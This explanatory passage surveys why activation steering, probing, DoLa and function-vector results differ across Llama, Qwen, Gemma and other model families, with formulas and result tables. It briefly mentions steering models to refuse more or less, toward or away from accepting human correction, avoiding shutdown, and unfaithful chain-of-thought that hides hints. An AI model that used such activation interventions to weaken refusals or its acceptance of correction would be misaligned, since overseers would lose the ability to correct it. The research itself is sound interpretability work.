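# Why representation engineering results vary so much between model families

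## What is representation engineering, and how do model families differ?

Representation engineering is a group of techniques for reading or changing a language model's behaviour through its internal activations, the numbers it computes between receiving text and producing the next word. Researchers use these techniques to detect dishonest answers, make models refuse more or less often, and remove hazardous knowledge, but how well they work depends heavily on the model.

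*Psychological Steering of Large Language Models* (Blas, Jia and Ferrara, 2026) applied the same method to fourteen open models. For each of five personality traits, the researchers computed a direction inside the model that separates statements typical of the trait from statements typical of its opposite. They then pushed the model along that direction while it answered questions about everyday situations, and searched each model separately for the layer and strength that worked best. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, scored 8.5 out of 10 with this method and 7.5 with a written personality description in the prompt instead. For Google's gemma-3-1b-it, which is about the same size, the search found only one valid score, for raising agreeableness. To count as valid, a score only had to come from text that stayed fluent and a trait that moved in the intended direction. Blas and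 colleagues dropped the model and left the cause to future work.

Google's larger Gemma 3 models did respond, with scores from 7.5 to 8.7. Steering beat the written prompt in eleven of the fourteen models, and the three exceptions were all Gemma 3 models. In a different experiment, however, steering worked much better on a Gemma model than on a Llama one. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) covers function vectors, which try to compress a task into a single vector. On the task of naming the category a thing belongs to ("animal" for "dog"), steering reached an accuracy of 0.902 on a Gemma base model and 0.085 on a Llama one, each at its best layer and strength. Models that did the tasks better unaided also tended to have higher steered accuracy, so the Llama model may have just been bad at this task.

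A model family is the set of models that one developer releases under one name, such as Llama 3, Qwen2.5 or Gemma 2. Its members usually share an architecture, a tokenizer and much of the training recipe (the data, objectives and order of stages).

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and gives each one a number. In the example that Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, uses, "cat" might become token 1777. A look-up table turns that number into a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers, and the vector passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has two sublayers. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each position by itself. Neither replaces the vector. Each adds something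 to it, so that for a whole layer

hₗ₊₁ = hₗ + Fₗ(hₗ)

where hₗ is the vector at one token position as it enters layer l, and Fₗ is everything the layer contributes (through attention, F also depends on the vectors at earlier positions). This running vector is the residual stream. Most representation engineering happens here, because whatever enters the stream at layer 10 stays available to layer 11 and beyond unless a later layer cancels it.

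After the last layer, a final matrix W converts the vector into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the model picks its next token from those scores. The logit lens applies the same matrix to the vector from an earlier layer. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) writes this as LogitLens(hₗ) = hₗW, where hₗ is the vector at layer l. If the vector from a middle layer already gives "Paris" a high score, that layer represents the answer in the same form the output uses. The lens misses information that the model stores in some other form.

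Before a sublayer reads the stream, most current models rescale it to a standard size. This step is a layer norm, and the usual variant is RMSNorm:

RMSNorm(x)ᵢ = gᵢ · xᵢ / √( (1/d) Σⱼ xⱼ² + ε )

Here d is the number of entries in the vector, g is a set of learned weights, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Doubling x leaves the result practically unchanged, so a sublayer after an RMSNorm responds to the stream's direction and hardly at all to its length. Braun mentions this as one possible reason why models would store features as directions. It also means that adding a vector of fixed length can have a large effect in one model and a small effect in another.

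### Steering, probing and unlearning

*Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) gave the field its name. It proposed studying patterns of activity across a whole layer, in contrast to mechanistic interpretability, which takes a network apart into neurons and circuits. It divided the work into reading (finding where a model represents a concept) and control (changing that representation). The default method ran a model on pairs of contrasting inputs, recorded the activations at the last token, and took the direction along which the differences within pairs varied most. The paper listed the simpler difference of means as an alternative. To control the model, Zou and colleagues added or subtracted the resulting vector, or removed the part of the activations that lay along it.

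Difference-of-means steering takes the average activation on examples with a behaviour minus the average on examples without it. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, built the version that many later experiments copy, known as CAA. They took questions with two answers, A and B, one of which shows the behaviour, mostly from an existing set of tests by the AI company Anthropic, and ran the model on each question twice, once with each letter at the end. The two inputs differ in a single token. The vector is

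v = (1/N) Σᵢ [ a(pᵢ, yᵢ⁺) − a(pᵢ, yᵢ⁻) ]

where a(p, y) is the residual stream at the chosen layer, read at the answer letter, when question p ends in letter y. The letter y⁺ shows the behaviour, y⁻ shows the opposite, and N is the number of questions. While the model writes its answer, the experimenter adds the vector at some strength α, so that h becomes h + αv. The added term αv is the steering vector, and steerability is how far the behaviour then moves in the intended direction. In Llama 2 13B Chat, for instance, the average probability of the answer that accepts correction by humans went from 0.57 to 0.83 with α = 1, and down to 0.45 with α = −1.

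The formula does not determine which layer to use, where to read and add the vector, or how strongly to apply it. Panickssery and colleagues tried every layer and found that layer 13 and its neighbours worked best in the 7-billion-parameter model, and usually layer 14 or 15 in the 13-billion one. They read the vector at the answer letter and added it at every token after the user's prompt. They limited its strength by hand because large multipliers spoiled the text. Even within one model, the recipe can also give different directions for the same behaviour, depending on the prompts used to extract them. In *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) extracted vectors from Llama 2 7B Chat with seven kinds of prompt. For the same behaviour and the same samples, the cosine similarity between the vectors (1 for the same direction,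 0 for unrelated ones) ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, though they steered about equally well on average.

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of the text from activations. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream, w·h + b, and predicts that the property is present when the sum is above zero. Training fits w and b to labelled examples without changing the language model. The weights w also form a direction that one can try to steer with, but a probe that detects a property accurately may steer poorly. Blas and colleagues trained probes on activations from models that had just answered "Yes" or "No" to whether a statement described them. The probes classified held-out examples perfectly in every case but worked poorly as steering vectors. On open-ended questions, none of the four probe types gave the strongest effect in more than 2.1% of comparisons,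 against 89.5% for a difference of means over the statements themselves. A difference of means over the same Yes/No activations gave the strongest effect in only 1.2%, so the choice of activations seems to have mattered far more than the method used to compute a direction from them.

Unlearning through activations changes the model's weights. Zou and colleagues had already trained small add-on matrices to move a model's activations towards chosen targets, and unlearning uses the same idea to remove unwanted knowledge. In representation misdirection (RMU), the researcher trains the model so that its activations on unwanted topics, such as how to make a pathogen, move towards a random vector. A second part of the training keeps its activations on ordinary text close to their original values. The researcher must again choose layers and a strength.

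### The assumption that a concept is a direction

These methods all assume that a concept corresponds roughly to a direction in activation space. Steering and probing clearly depend on this assumption. Unlearning depends on it more loosely, because pushing activations along an arbitrary direction can disable a topic only if later layers rely on the direction of the residual stream.

The linear representation hypothesis goes back to word vectors, where "king" minus "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman". *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) separates a strong form, in which all the features a network uses are directions, from a weak form, in which some are. The strong form is false, since GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, for example, arrange the days of the week in a circle. Many cases support the weak form, but it is hard to refute because any concept that turns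 out not to be a direction can be treated as an exception.

Results can depend on how the experimenter defines the concept. Lee and colleagues give the example of a small model trained on the board game Othello. Probes that looked for "my piece" and "your piece" were right 99% of the time, while probes that looked for black and white pieces were right 62 to 75% of the time. The lower score alone might suggest that the model does not store the board linearly. They conclude that a claim of linearity can be judged true or false only for a particular model, location in the model, concept and set of test data. Whether a linear probe can read the concept is also a separate question from whether the model uses it to produce its output. Evidence from one model may not hold for another with different data or architecture.

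Decent evidence supports the assumption as a working approximation. In the thirteen models that Blas and colleagues kept, 96% of the curves relating steering strength to the target trait were at least roughly straight (a linear fit explained 75% or more of the variation). That figure covers settings they had already selected for working well, so it provides little evidence about settings where steering fails.

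### What differs between families

The table compares three models of similar size, based on their developers' technical reports and configuration files. A chat template is the set of markers that a developer puts around each turn of a conversation. Distillation means training a model to imitate the output probabilities of a larger one. Post-training is all training after pretraining: supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example answers, preference optimisation (such as DPO) on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning. Safety training is the part of post-training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests.

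| What differs | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokenizer vocabulary | about 128,000 | about 152,000 | about 256,000 |
| Chat template | system message | default system message | no system message |
| RMSNorm placement | before each sublayer | before each sublayer | before and after each sublayer |
| Depth and width | 32 layers, 4,096 numbers | 28 layers, 3,584 numbers | 42 layers, 3,584 numbers |
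| Pretraining data | about 15 trillion tokens | about 18 trillion tokens | about 8 trillion tokens |
| Distillation in pretraining | none reported | none reported | yes |
| Post-training | SFT, rejection sampling, DPO | SFT, DPO, reinforcement learning | SFT, reinforcement learning, model merging |
| Other sizes | 70B, 405B | 0.5B to 72B | 2B, 27B |

Any of these rows could plausibly alter a steering result. Pretraining data is a less obvious candidate than the norms or the template, but Lee and colleagues report that in GPT-J and OLMo 7B, relations common in the training text, such as country and capital, had a linear form, while rare ones, such as company and chief executive, did not. Families trained on different text might therefore differ in which concepts have a usable direction at all. Moving from Llama to Gemma changes nearly every row at once, so comparing the two is not enough to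 identify which difference caused a gap in steerability.

### Three meanings of "does not generalise"

Researchers who report that a result failed to generalise to another model may mean any of three things.

A vector extracted from a model in one family should not be expected to work in a model from another. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B have residual streams of different widths, so a vector from one cannot be added to the other. Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B happen to share a width, but each model developed its own coordinates during training, so there is no reason to expect the same vector to mean the same thing in both. Vectors can transfer between closely related models. Panickssery and colleagues used vectors from the Llama 2 7B base model to steer the chat model, which began as a copy of it, with most success between layers 10 and 15.

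**The old settings fail.** Here the researcher computes a new vector in the new model but keeps the layer, position or strength that worked before. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) found that steering at the middle layer, a common rule of thumb, had no effect on Gemma-2-2B or OLMo-2-1B-Instruct. Steering at a layer chosen with a measure based on the logit lens redirected the completions of both. Strength is as easy to get wrong. Blas and colleagues criticise earlier searches that tried only values between 0.4 and 1.5, or that measured strength in unit vectors when the best setting might be tens of thousands of units. They instead scaled strength by the distance between the two groups of activations at each layer and raised it until the text was no longer fluent. Steering then beat prompting in 11 of 14 models, whereas an earlier test of much the same method had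 favoured prompting. They credit the wider search, although they had also changed which tokens received the vector.

**The whole method fails** when steering still has no effect after the researcher computes a new vector and retunes everything. Da Silva and colleagues, who tested up to 36 models, report several families that showed no gain from steering even after heavy tuning. This is the most serious kind of failure and the hardest to establish, because a wider search might have found a setting that works. The gemma-3-1b-it result looks like an example. Blas and colleagues tried every layer and four schedules for adding the vector, but they raised the strength in whole-number steps and stopped once fluency dropped. They would have got the same null result from a model that becomes incoherent at a strength of 1 but responds well at 0.3.

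## How unevenly does steering work from one model to another?

Da Silva and colleagues ran one of the broadest tests of whether steering methods work on new models. They applied three methods, which earlier researchers had tried on only a handful of models, to up to 36 models from 14 families, with roughly 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Tuning helped a good deal, but many models still gained little or nothing.

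### DoLa

DoLa (decoding by contrasting layers) changes how the next token is picked from the model's output, without adding a steering vector. It is based on the assumption that factual knowledge sits mostly in the later layers. If so, a true answer should gain much of its probability late in the network, while a common misconception may already look likely earlier on. DoLa therefore favours tokens whose probability grows from earlier to later layers.

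At each step, DoLa applies the logit lens to a set of candidate layers, which gives a probability distribution over the next token for each one. It picks the candidate whose distribution differs most from the final layer's, by a standard measure called Jensen-Shannon divergence. The new probability of a token x is then proportional to

q_L(x) / q_P(x)

where q_L is the probability at the final layer and q_P the probability at the chosen earlier layer. A cutoff removes every token whose final probability is below some fraction of the top token's. Without it, a token that rose from one in a billion to one in a million would win.

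Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia, and the probability of "Sydney" rises from 0.30 at the early layer to 0.45 at the final layer, while that of "Canberra" rises from 0.05 to 0.40. Ordinary decoding picks Sydney because its final probability is higher, but DoLa picks Canberra because its probability grew by a factor of 8, compared with 1.5 for Sydney.

Da Silva and colleagues tested DoLa on ten models, using TruthfulQA and FACTOR. TruthfulQA consists of questions that many people answer with a misconception, and its MC2 score is the share of probability that a model gives to the true answers on a list. FACTOR measures how often a model picks the correct continuation of a news text. For each model, they tried four ranges of candidate layers and then six cutoffs. On TruthfulQA, they kept the setting with the best MC1 score, which measures how often a model ranks the single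 correct answer first.

| Model | MC2, normal | MC2, DoLa | FACTOR, normal | FACTOR, DoLa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | 0.41 | 0.52 | 58% | 63% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.37 | 0.52 | 51% | 48% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.43 | 0.44 | 72% | 73% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.49 | 0.49 | 76% | 76% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 76% | 76% |
| OLMo 7B | 0.40 | 0.40 | 67% | 67% |
| Qwen 2 7B | 0.58 | 0.51 | 69% | 68% |
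| Llama 2 70B | 0.54 | 0.54 | 83% | 82% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.56 | 0.56 | 85% | 86% |
| Qwen 2 72B | 0.63 | 0.46 | 82% | 82% |

The original DoLa study covered only the Llama 1 family, which is one of the two families that gained much. Llama 1's gain is also smaller than first reported, because Da Silva and colleagues corrected a scoring error. Pythia gained on TruthfulQA but lost three points on FACTOR, so it is hard to say that DoLa made it more factual.

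The two Qwen results on TruthfulQA are not clear-cut. Qwen 2 72B's MC2 fell from 0.63 without DoLa to 0.46 at the cutoff with the best MC1, but only to 0.60 at the cutoff used in the original DoLa paper. For Qwen 2 7B, Da Silva and colleagues give a baseline of 0.58 in their main table and 0.49 in their appendix, so DoLa may have lowered the score or slightly raised it.

Later models show similar results. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) tested 24 settings of this kind of layer contrast on models including Mistral-7B and Qwen-8B. The test used 200 questions that a model had confidently answered wrong and 200 that it had confidently answered right, and a setting had to preserve at least 97% of the right answers. No setting produced a meaningful net gain. One setting on Qwen-8B corrected 4% of the errors but made almost half of the right answers wrong. *How Contrastive Decoding Enhances Large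 Audio Language Models* (2026) found that DoLa was also inconsistent, and sometimes harmful, on models that take audio as input.

Da Silva and colleagues offer an explanation for the failures. They used the logit lens to track the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers through the layers, and found that both stayed low and then rose sharply at the same layer. The layers before that point contain little information about either answer, at least in a form the logit lens can read, so dividing by those layers' probabilities does not help distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

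### Function vectors and task vectors

A model given "hot → cold, big → small, tall →" will usually answer "short", because the examples show that the task is to give opposites. Researchers use function vectors and task vectors to try to capture what the examples contributed and insert it into a prompt that has none.

The original kind of function vector comes from attention heads. Each attention sublayer has many heads, which work in parallel and each contribute their own output to the residual stream. Llama-3.1 8B has 32 heads in each of 32 layers, or 1,024 in total. To build the vector for a task, the researcher

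1. runs the model on many prompts with ten correct examples each, and records the average output of every head;
2. runs it on prompts whose examples are randomly paired, and inserts the average output of one head at a time to see how far the right answer recovers;
3. adds up the average outputs of the n heads that helped most.

The result is v = Σ āₕ, the sum of the average outputs āₕ of the n chosen heads. The researcher multiplies v by a strength and adds it to the residual stream at one layer. *Steerable but Not Decodable* uses the same name for a simpler vector, the average activation with examples minus the average without them.

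To use a task vector, the researcher only has to choose a layer and doesn't need to search for attention heads. The researcher runs the model on a prompt with five examples, copies the residual stream at that layer, and uses it to replace the residual stream at the same layer in a prompt with no examples. This removes all of the old activation at the patched position, though later layers can still read the question from earlier tokens.

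Da Silva and colleagues tested both methods on eleven tasks: antonyms, past tenses, capital cities, and translation in both directions between English and four other languages. They compared each score with the model's own accuracy when given five examples in the prompt (5-shot accuracy), so steering could count as a success even on a weak model if the vector replaced the examples well. For function vectors, they first tried two values of n at a strength of 1, following the original study, and then searched eight values of n and eight strengths. They tried every layer in both searches.

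| Share of 5-shot accuracy reached | Function vectors, default settings | Function vectors, after search | Task vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% or more | 47% of model-task pairs | 76% | 69% |
| 75% or more | 37% | 68% | 54% |
| 90% or more | 20% | 52% | 35% |
| 100% or more | 12% | 28% | 16% |

With the wider search, 52% of pairs reached 90%, up from 20% at the default settings. About three in five of the successes would therefore have counted as failures at the defaults. Any comparison that reuses one model's settings on others risks the same error.

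Function vectors need far more attention heads to work in Mistral 7B v0.3 than in GPT-J, an older model. In the paper that introduced function vectors, GPT-J's performance levelled off after about ten heads. On capital cities, GPT-J came close to its best score with only two of its 448 heads. Mistral's function vector had no effect on the same task until it included 128 heads, and it kept improving up to 512. With the default settings, which stop at 16 heads for a model of this size, function vectors would have wrongly appeared not to work on Mistral.

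The 52% is also somewhat generous. Da Silva and colleagues took the best result from up to 64 combinations at every layer, measured on the same 50 test words, so some of those results must be partly due to luck. Even so, 24% of the pairs never reached half of the 5-shot accuracy. Translation out of English was poor in many models. Settings cannot easily explain these cases, so they are more likely to be real failures of the method.

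The best layer also varied widely between models and tasks. Post-training tended to improve function vectors but not task vectors, which worked reasonably well in all seven of the larger models tested.

### What might cause the differences?

Da Silva and colleagues looked for a cause of the failures in the models' designs. They compared the number of layers and attention heads, vocabulary size, width, type of attention, activation function (the non-linear step inside each feed-forward network) and context length, but found no pattern that matched the failures.

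This comparison rules out less than it might seem to, because it was informal and the models differ in many ways at once. Nearly all of them use the SwiGLU activation function. The exceptions are GPT-J, Pythia and Gemma 2, so an effect of the activation function couldn't be separated from the effects of everything else that is unusual about those three families.

Da Silva and colleagues had a more specific hypothesis about pretraining. Many recent developers add a second stage, with better text and a much lower learning rate, and this might produce the late jump in probability that seems to stop DoLa from working. They tested this using checkpoints that OLMo's developers had published from different points in training, and found no significant difference between the end of the first stage and the end of the second. The late jump was already there after 100 billion tokens, very early in training.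 They do not treat one model as conclusive, but they also list Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B v0.1 as having no second stage, and DoLa did almost nothing for any of them, which counts against the hypothesis too.

They also speculate about the amount of training data. Llama 1 7B and Pythia 6.9B, the two models that DoLa helped on TruthfulQA, were trained on about 1 trillion and 300 billion tokens respectively, fewer than any other model in the DoLa test with a published token count. But the OLMo checkpoint had been trained on only a third as much text as Pythia and already showed the late jump. If the jump is why DoLa fails, the amount of training data is probably not the main reason for the failure.

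When Da Silva and colleagues applied the logit lens to Gemma 2 9B, the top token had a probability of nearly 1.0 even in early layers, which they saw in no other model. They point out that Google trained it by distillation. That could be the reason, but Gemma 2 also has a different arrangement of layer norms and a much larger vocabulary. Distillation also cannot explain why function vectors did especially badly on Gemma 2 27B, which Google trained without distillation, according to the Gemma 2 technical report.

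One further measurement may be a clue. Da Silva and colleagues defined a quantity called apathy, which is high when a sublayer's output barely changes the residual stream:

A(r, h) = (1 + cos(r, h)) · (‖r‖ − ‖h‖)

Here r is the residual stream, h is what the sublayer adds to it, and ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. In some models apathy stays low for many layers, so the stream keeps changing for longer. Apathy seems to start rising at about the layer where the answer's probability jumps, though the evidence so far is a visual match between two sets of curves. If so, models differ in how late in the layers the answer is determined, and a method that assumes a fixed schedule will work well for only some of them.

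### Newer models and other kinds of steering

Most safety researchers don't use DoLa, function vectors or task vectors, and many of the models above are now old. Some work from 2026 tests ordinary steering vectors on newer models.

Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, tried to make models more open about what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint pointing to a wrong option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured it, and checked whether the model's written reasoning, its chain of thought, mentioned the hint. Their main steering vector was the difference in means between reasoning that mentioned the hint and reasoning that did not.

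Steering worked reliably only on Gemma 3 12B. With the professor hint, the share of answers that mentioned the hint rose by 0.26 on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and by 0.10 on BBH, a set of reasoning puzzles. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, the share rose by an average of 0.07 across four kinds of hint. Gemma 3 4B hardly changed on any of these tests. Qwen 3.5 9B hardly changed on MMLU and BBH, and on GPQA its share rose for some hints and fell for others. The two Gemma models therefore differed from each other about as much as models from different families did.

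Within a model, by contrast, the vectors were nearly interchangeable. Four ways of building the vector all gave Gemma 3 12B a rise of 0.24 to 0.28 on MMLU. A vector built from one dataset worked about as well on a second dataset as the vector built from that second dataset. Some Qwen vectors even worked on GPQA though they were built from datasets where steering had no effect. The extraction therefore seems to have found something useful even where adding the vector had no visible effect.

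The two weaker models may not be unsteerable. Nguyen and colleagues picked each layer with a probe that had overfitted its training data, which they acknowledge is a weak criterion. For Gemma 3 4B on GPQA, this method selected layer 3 for one hint and layer 33 for another. They also used the same three steering strengths in every model. Qwen's average effect across the GPQA hints was small and appeared only at the highest strength, which suggests that a wider search might have found a larger effect.

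The right steering strength can also vary widely between models. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026), Fan, Cheng and colleagues generated 1.4 million steered answers from three small models, with 150 target concepts ranging from the use of emojis to the persona of a caring friend. When they used a probe's weights as the steering vector, Llama 3.2 3B needed less than a twentieth of the strength that Qwen3 1.7B or Gemma 2 2B did. In *Steering Under Compression* (2026), Gemma 2 9B needed a range of strengths about ten times wider than three other models did, so the experimenters left it out of their main comparison.

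Fan and colleagues counted an answer as a success if it was coherent and showed the concept. The ranking of the models depended on how they built the vector:

| Vector | Qwen3 1.7B | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 18.7% | 22.2% | 16.1% |
| Probe weights | 10.7% | 23.2% | 18.4% |

Qwen has a higher rate than Llama with one vector and a lower rate with the other, so neither result alone would justify calling either model more steerable. The rates are low partly because they seem to cover all the strengths tried, including many that were far too weak or too strong. They indicate how wide the usable range of strengths is, and the best achievable rate could be much higher.

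### Cases where steering is consistent

Steering sometimes works across families. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, studied models that call tools, such as a weather service or a calendar, by writing the tool's name. They averaged a model's activations over two or three requests for each tool. To switch a call from one tool to another, they added 0.7 times the difference between the two tools' averages to the activations at the last layer, just before the model began to write.

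The researchers tested this on eight models from the Gemma 3, Qwen and Llama 3.1 families, using 15 invented tools, which gave 210 ordered pairs. Steering produced the intended tool in 56% to 78% of pairs, depending on the model, compared with 0% to 1% without it. In the models where the researchers tried random vectors of the same length, these switched at most three of the 210 pairs. Some of the failures with steering occurred because four tool names began with "get", and an intervention that affects only the first token cannot choose between them. Among the 165 pairs that could be switched, steering succeeded in 72% to 99%, depending on the model.

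Two features of this design probably made the results more even across models. First, the steering vector is the difference between two averages, which is larger in a model with larger activations, so a multiplier of 0.7 means something similar in each model. Second, the vector is added at the last layer, where almost no further processing follows. At that layer, a vector that simply raised the score of the tool's name did at least as well.

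The same eight models' results varied much more when the tools were more realistic. On a set of functions for handling retail orders, the success rate ranged from 10% for Gemma 3 4B to 77% for Qwen3 8B, and was only 37% for the larger Qwen3 14B. Each figure comes from 30 pairs, so small differences mean little, but the gap between 10% and 77% is too large to be due to chance.

Other positive results come from researchers who tuned each model separately. *Topological Steering* (2026) reports gains on all six models tested, from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 families, using a method that replaces the plain difference of means. The best layer was 8 for one Qwen model and 16 for Llama 3.1 8B. For three others it was 20, the last layer searched, so a deeper layer may work better for them.

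*Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?* (2026) uses a steering vector to make a model rely more on either the prompt or what it learned in training when the two conflict. The researchers chose the direction and strengths for each model on a single dataset and used them unchanged on others. On Mistral 7B v0.3, accuracy rose in all eight comparisons, by 1.8 to 21.2 percentage points, and most results on the other models were also positive. Settings may therefore carry over better between datasets than between models.

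*Steerable but Not Decodable* found that function vectors raised accuracy over a prompt with no examples in all six models, from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families, by 0.25 to 0.41 on average over twelve tasks. This is compatible with the results of Da Silva and colleagues, who tested whether a vector could match a prompt with five examples. That is much harder, and a vector can easily improve on the first prompt without matching the second. Results also varied widely by task and model. Steering formed past tenses with an accuracy of at least 0.82 on every model, while its accuracy at capitalising a word was 0.41 to 0.87 on Llama and Gemma and less than 0.09 on Mistral.

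Some patterns hold across model families. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026) found that the same measure predicts steerability in six Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama models. The measure is how well a behaviour's positive and negative examples separate.

Steering may work differently in two models even when it succeeds in both. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, adding the vector for naming an object's colour to Mistral's chat model increased how often the answer appeared among the logit lens's top ten tokens at intermediate layers, from 1% of cases to 92%. On the Llama base model, steering reached an accuracy of 0.88 at naming capitals, but the logit lens showed the answer in at most 8% of cases.

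Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) found another difference in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, using function vectors built from attention heads. Their Llama model responded specifically to the vector for the task. Their Qwen model also responded to several other structured directions of the same length, so the success of steering in Qwen was weaker evidence that the vector represented the task. The vectors were 26 times the size of the change that correct examples normally cause in Llama and 77 times in Qwen, and they had almost no effect at the natural size. However, the researchers tested Llama on translation into Spanish and Qwen on past tenses, so the tasks may account for the difference.

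## Does the behaviour being steered matter more than the model?

Some comparisons between models, such as that of Shih and colleagues, change the behaviour as well as the model. If some behaviours are much easier to steer than others, part of the apparent variation between models comes from differences between behaviours, or between the datasets used to represent them. The evidence partly supports this explanation. Behaviours rank in a similar order from easiest to hardest to steer across model families, but the size of the effect on a single behaviour can still differ several-fold between families.

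### Steerability across 40 datasets

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, made the original case that the dataset matters more. They built CAA vectors for 40 sets of two-choice questions, on subjects ranging from religious belief to the wish to avoid being shut down, and tested them on Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen1.5 14B Chat. For each question they measured the model's leaning towards the behaviour as

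m = logit(y⁺) − logit(y⁻)

where y⁺ is again the answer that shows the behaviour. They added the vector at seven multipliers between −1.5 and 1.5, averaged m over the test questions at each multiplier, and fitted a straight line. The slope of that line is their measure of steerability. With a slope of 2, raising the multiplier by 1 makes the odds of the behaviour's answer about seven times higher (e² ≈ 7.4).

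The rank correlation between the two models' slopes was 0.77, where 1 means the datasets came in the same order and 0 means the orders were unrelated. In an appendix, Tan and colleagues added Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 70B and found high correlations for every pair. A poor choice of layer does not seem to explain the weak results on some datasets, because when they repeated the layer search on the worst datasets, the best layer stayed the same for almost all of them.

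The researchers concluded that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset. The correlation between the two models' rankings of the datasets was about 0.77 with the original prompts, but 0.59 when the prompts were changed, for example by telling the model that humans were watching it. Squaring these correlations suggests that the models share roughly 59% of the variation in rank with the original prompts and 34% with the changed ones. Noise in the measurements lowers both figures, so the true overlap may be larger. The vectors also generalised better to the new prompts in Llama, where the order of datasets before and after the change correlated at 0.89, than in Qwen, where it correlated at 0.69.

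### Splitting the variation into parts

A correlation between two models ignores how strongly each one responds overall. The following invented steerability scores show why this matters.

| | Formal tone | Flattery | Rhyme | Model's mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 8 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Model B | 5 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Model C | 5 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Behaviour's mean | 6 | 4 | 2 | 4 |

Each score is the sum of four terms:

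score = overall mean + model effect + behaviour effect + interaction

The overall mean is 4. A model's effect is its mean minus 4, which gives +1, 0 and −1. The behaviours' effects are +2, 0 and −2. The interaction is what remains of a score after subtracting the overall mean and both effects. For formal tone in model A, the mean and effects add up to 4 + 1 + 2 = 7, and the score is 8, so the interaction is +1. Model A's interaction for flattery is −1, model B's are −1 for formal tone and +1 for flattery, and the rest are zero.

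To find how much each part contributes, square the effects and add them up over all nine cells:

| Part | Calculation | Sum of squares | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 3 × (1² + 0² + 1²) | 6 | 17.6% |
| Behaviour | 3 × (2² + 0² + 2²) | 24 | 70.6% |
| Interaction | 1² + 1² + 1² + 1² | 4 | 11.8% |
| Total | | 34 | 100% |

Here the behaviour matters most. Subtracting 3 from each of model C's scores doesn't change the order of the behaviours in any model or any correlation between models, but it raises the model's share to 60% and lowers the behaviour's to 34%. A correlation of 0.77 therefore shows that datasets roughly keep their order from one model to another, but it cannot show that the dataset matters more than the model.

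A real version of this calculation would need scores on a common scale, and a one-logit difference may not mean the same thing in two models. It would also need several measurements per cell, for example on fresh samples of questions, because one measurement is not enough to distinguish the interaction from noise.

### Questions that move the wrong way

Averages over a dataset also hide large differences between its questions. Tan and colleagues fitted a slope to each question separately and found that, in several datasets, the vector pushed the model away from the intended behaviour on almost half of the questions. Braun and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 datasets of the same kind and found that this happened on about a third of all questions, with the share in individual datasets ranging from 3% to 50%.

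The answer format is one cause. Tan and colleagues randomised which letter stood for the behaviour, so the vector could not simply encode "A" or "B". Even so, vectors for accepting a neutral change of goals worked better when B stood for the behaviour, and vectors for one kind of self-awareness worked better when A did. In datasets with Yes/No answers, steering towards "Yes" was generally easier. These effects concern how far steering moves an answer, whereas the familiar tendency of models to favour one letter affects where the answer starts. The format explained much of the variation between questions in some datasets but little in others.

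Llama and Qwen were less alike in the spread between questions in a dataset (a correlation of 0.47) than in the average slopes (0.77). Braun found a similar contrast within Llama 2 7B Chat, using vectors built from different kinds of prompt. The vectors' success across datasets often correlated above 0.8, but their success on individual questions correlated much less, and for some pairs negatively. A small test set could therefore make two models look different merely because of the questions in it.

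### What makes a behaviour easy to steer?

A steering vector makes the same change to every activation, so it should work best when the behaviour changes the activations in a similar way on every question. Braun and colleagues tested this idea with two measures. For each question i, let dᵢ be the difference in activations between the answer that shows the behaviour and the answer that doesn't. The steering vector v is the average of all the dᵢ. One of the two measures, directional agreement, is the average cosine similarity between dᵢ and v.

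Their other measure is how well the two groups of activations separate along the line through their means:

d′ = |μ₊ − μ₋| / √( ½(σ₊² + σ₋²) )

Here μ₊ and μ₋ are the groups' average positions on that line, and σ₊ and σ₋ are their standard deviations. Datasets with higher agreement or higher d′ had larger steering effects and fewer questions that moved the wrong way.

Part of this link may come from the length of the vector. When the individual differences point in different directions, they partly cancel out, and their average is short. Braun found that a typical individual difference was about twice as long as the steering vector in the most steerable datasets and more than four times as long in the least steerable. A multiplier of 1 therefore gives a smaller push in the datasets that already look hard to steer. A larger multiplier might make up for some of that, but it would probably push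 the questions that move the wrong way even further.

Braun's experiments covered only one model. Bhattarai and Alhanai tested similar measures on the six Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama models, with 38 multiple-choice datasets on personality, truthfulness and safety. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio:

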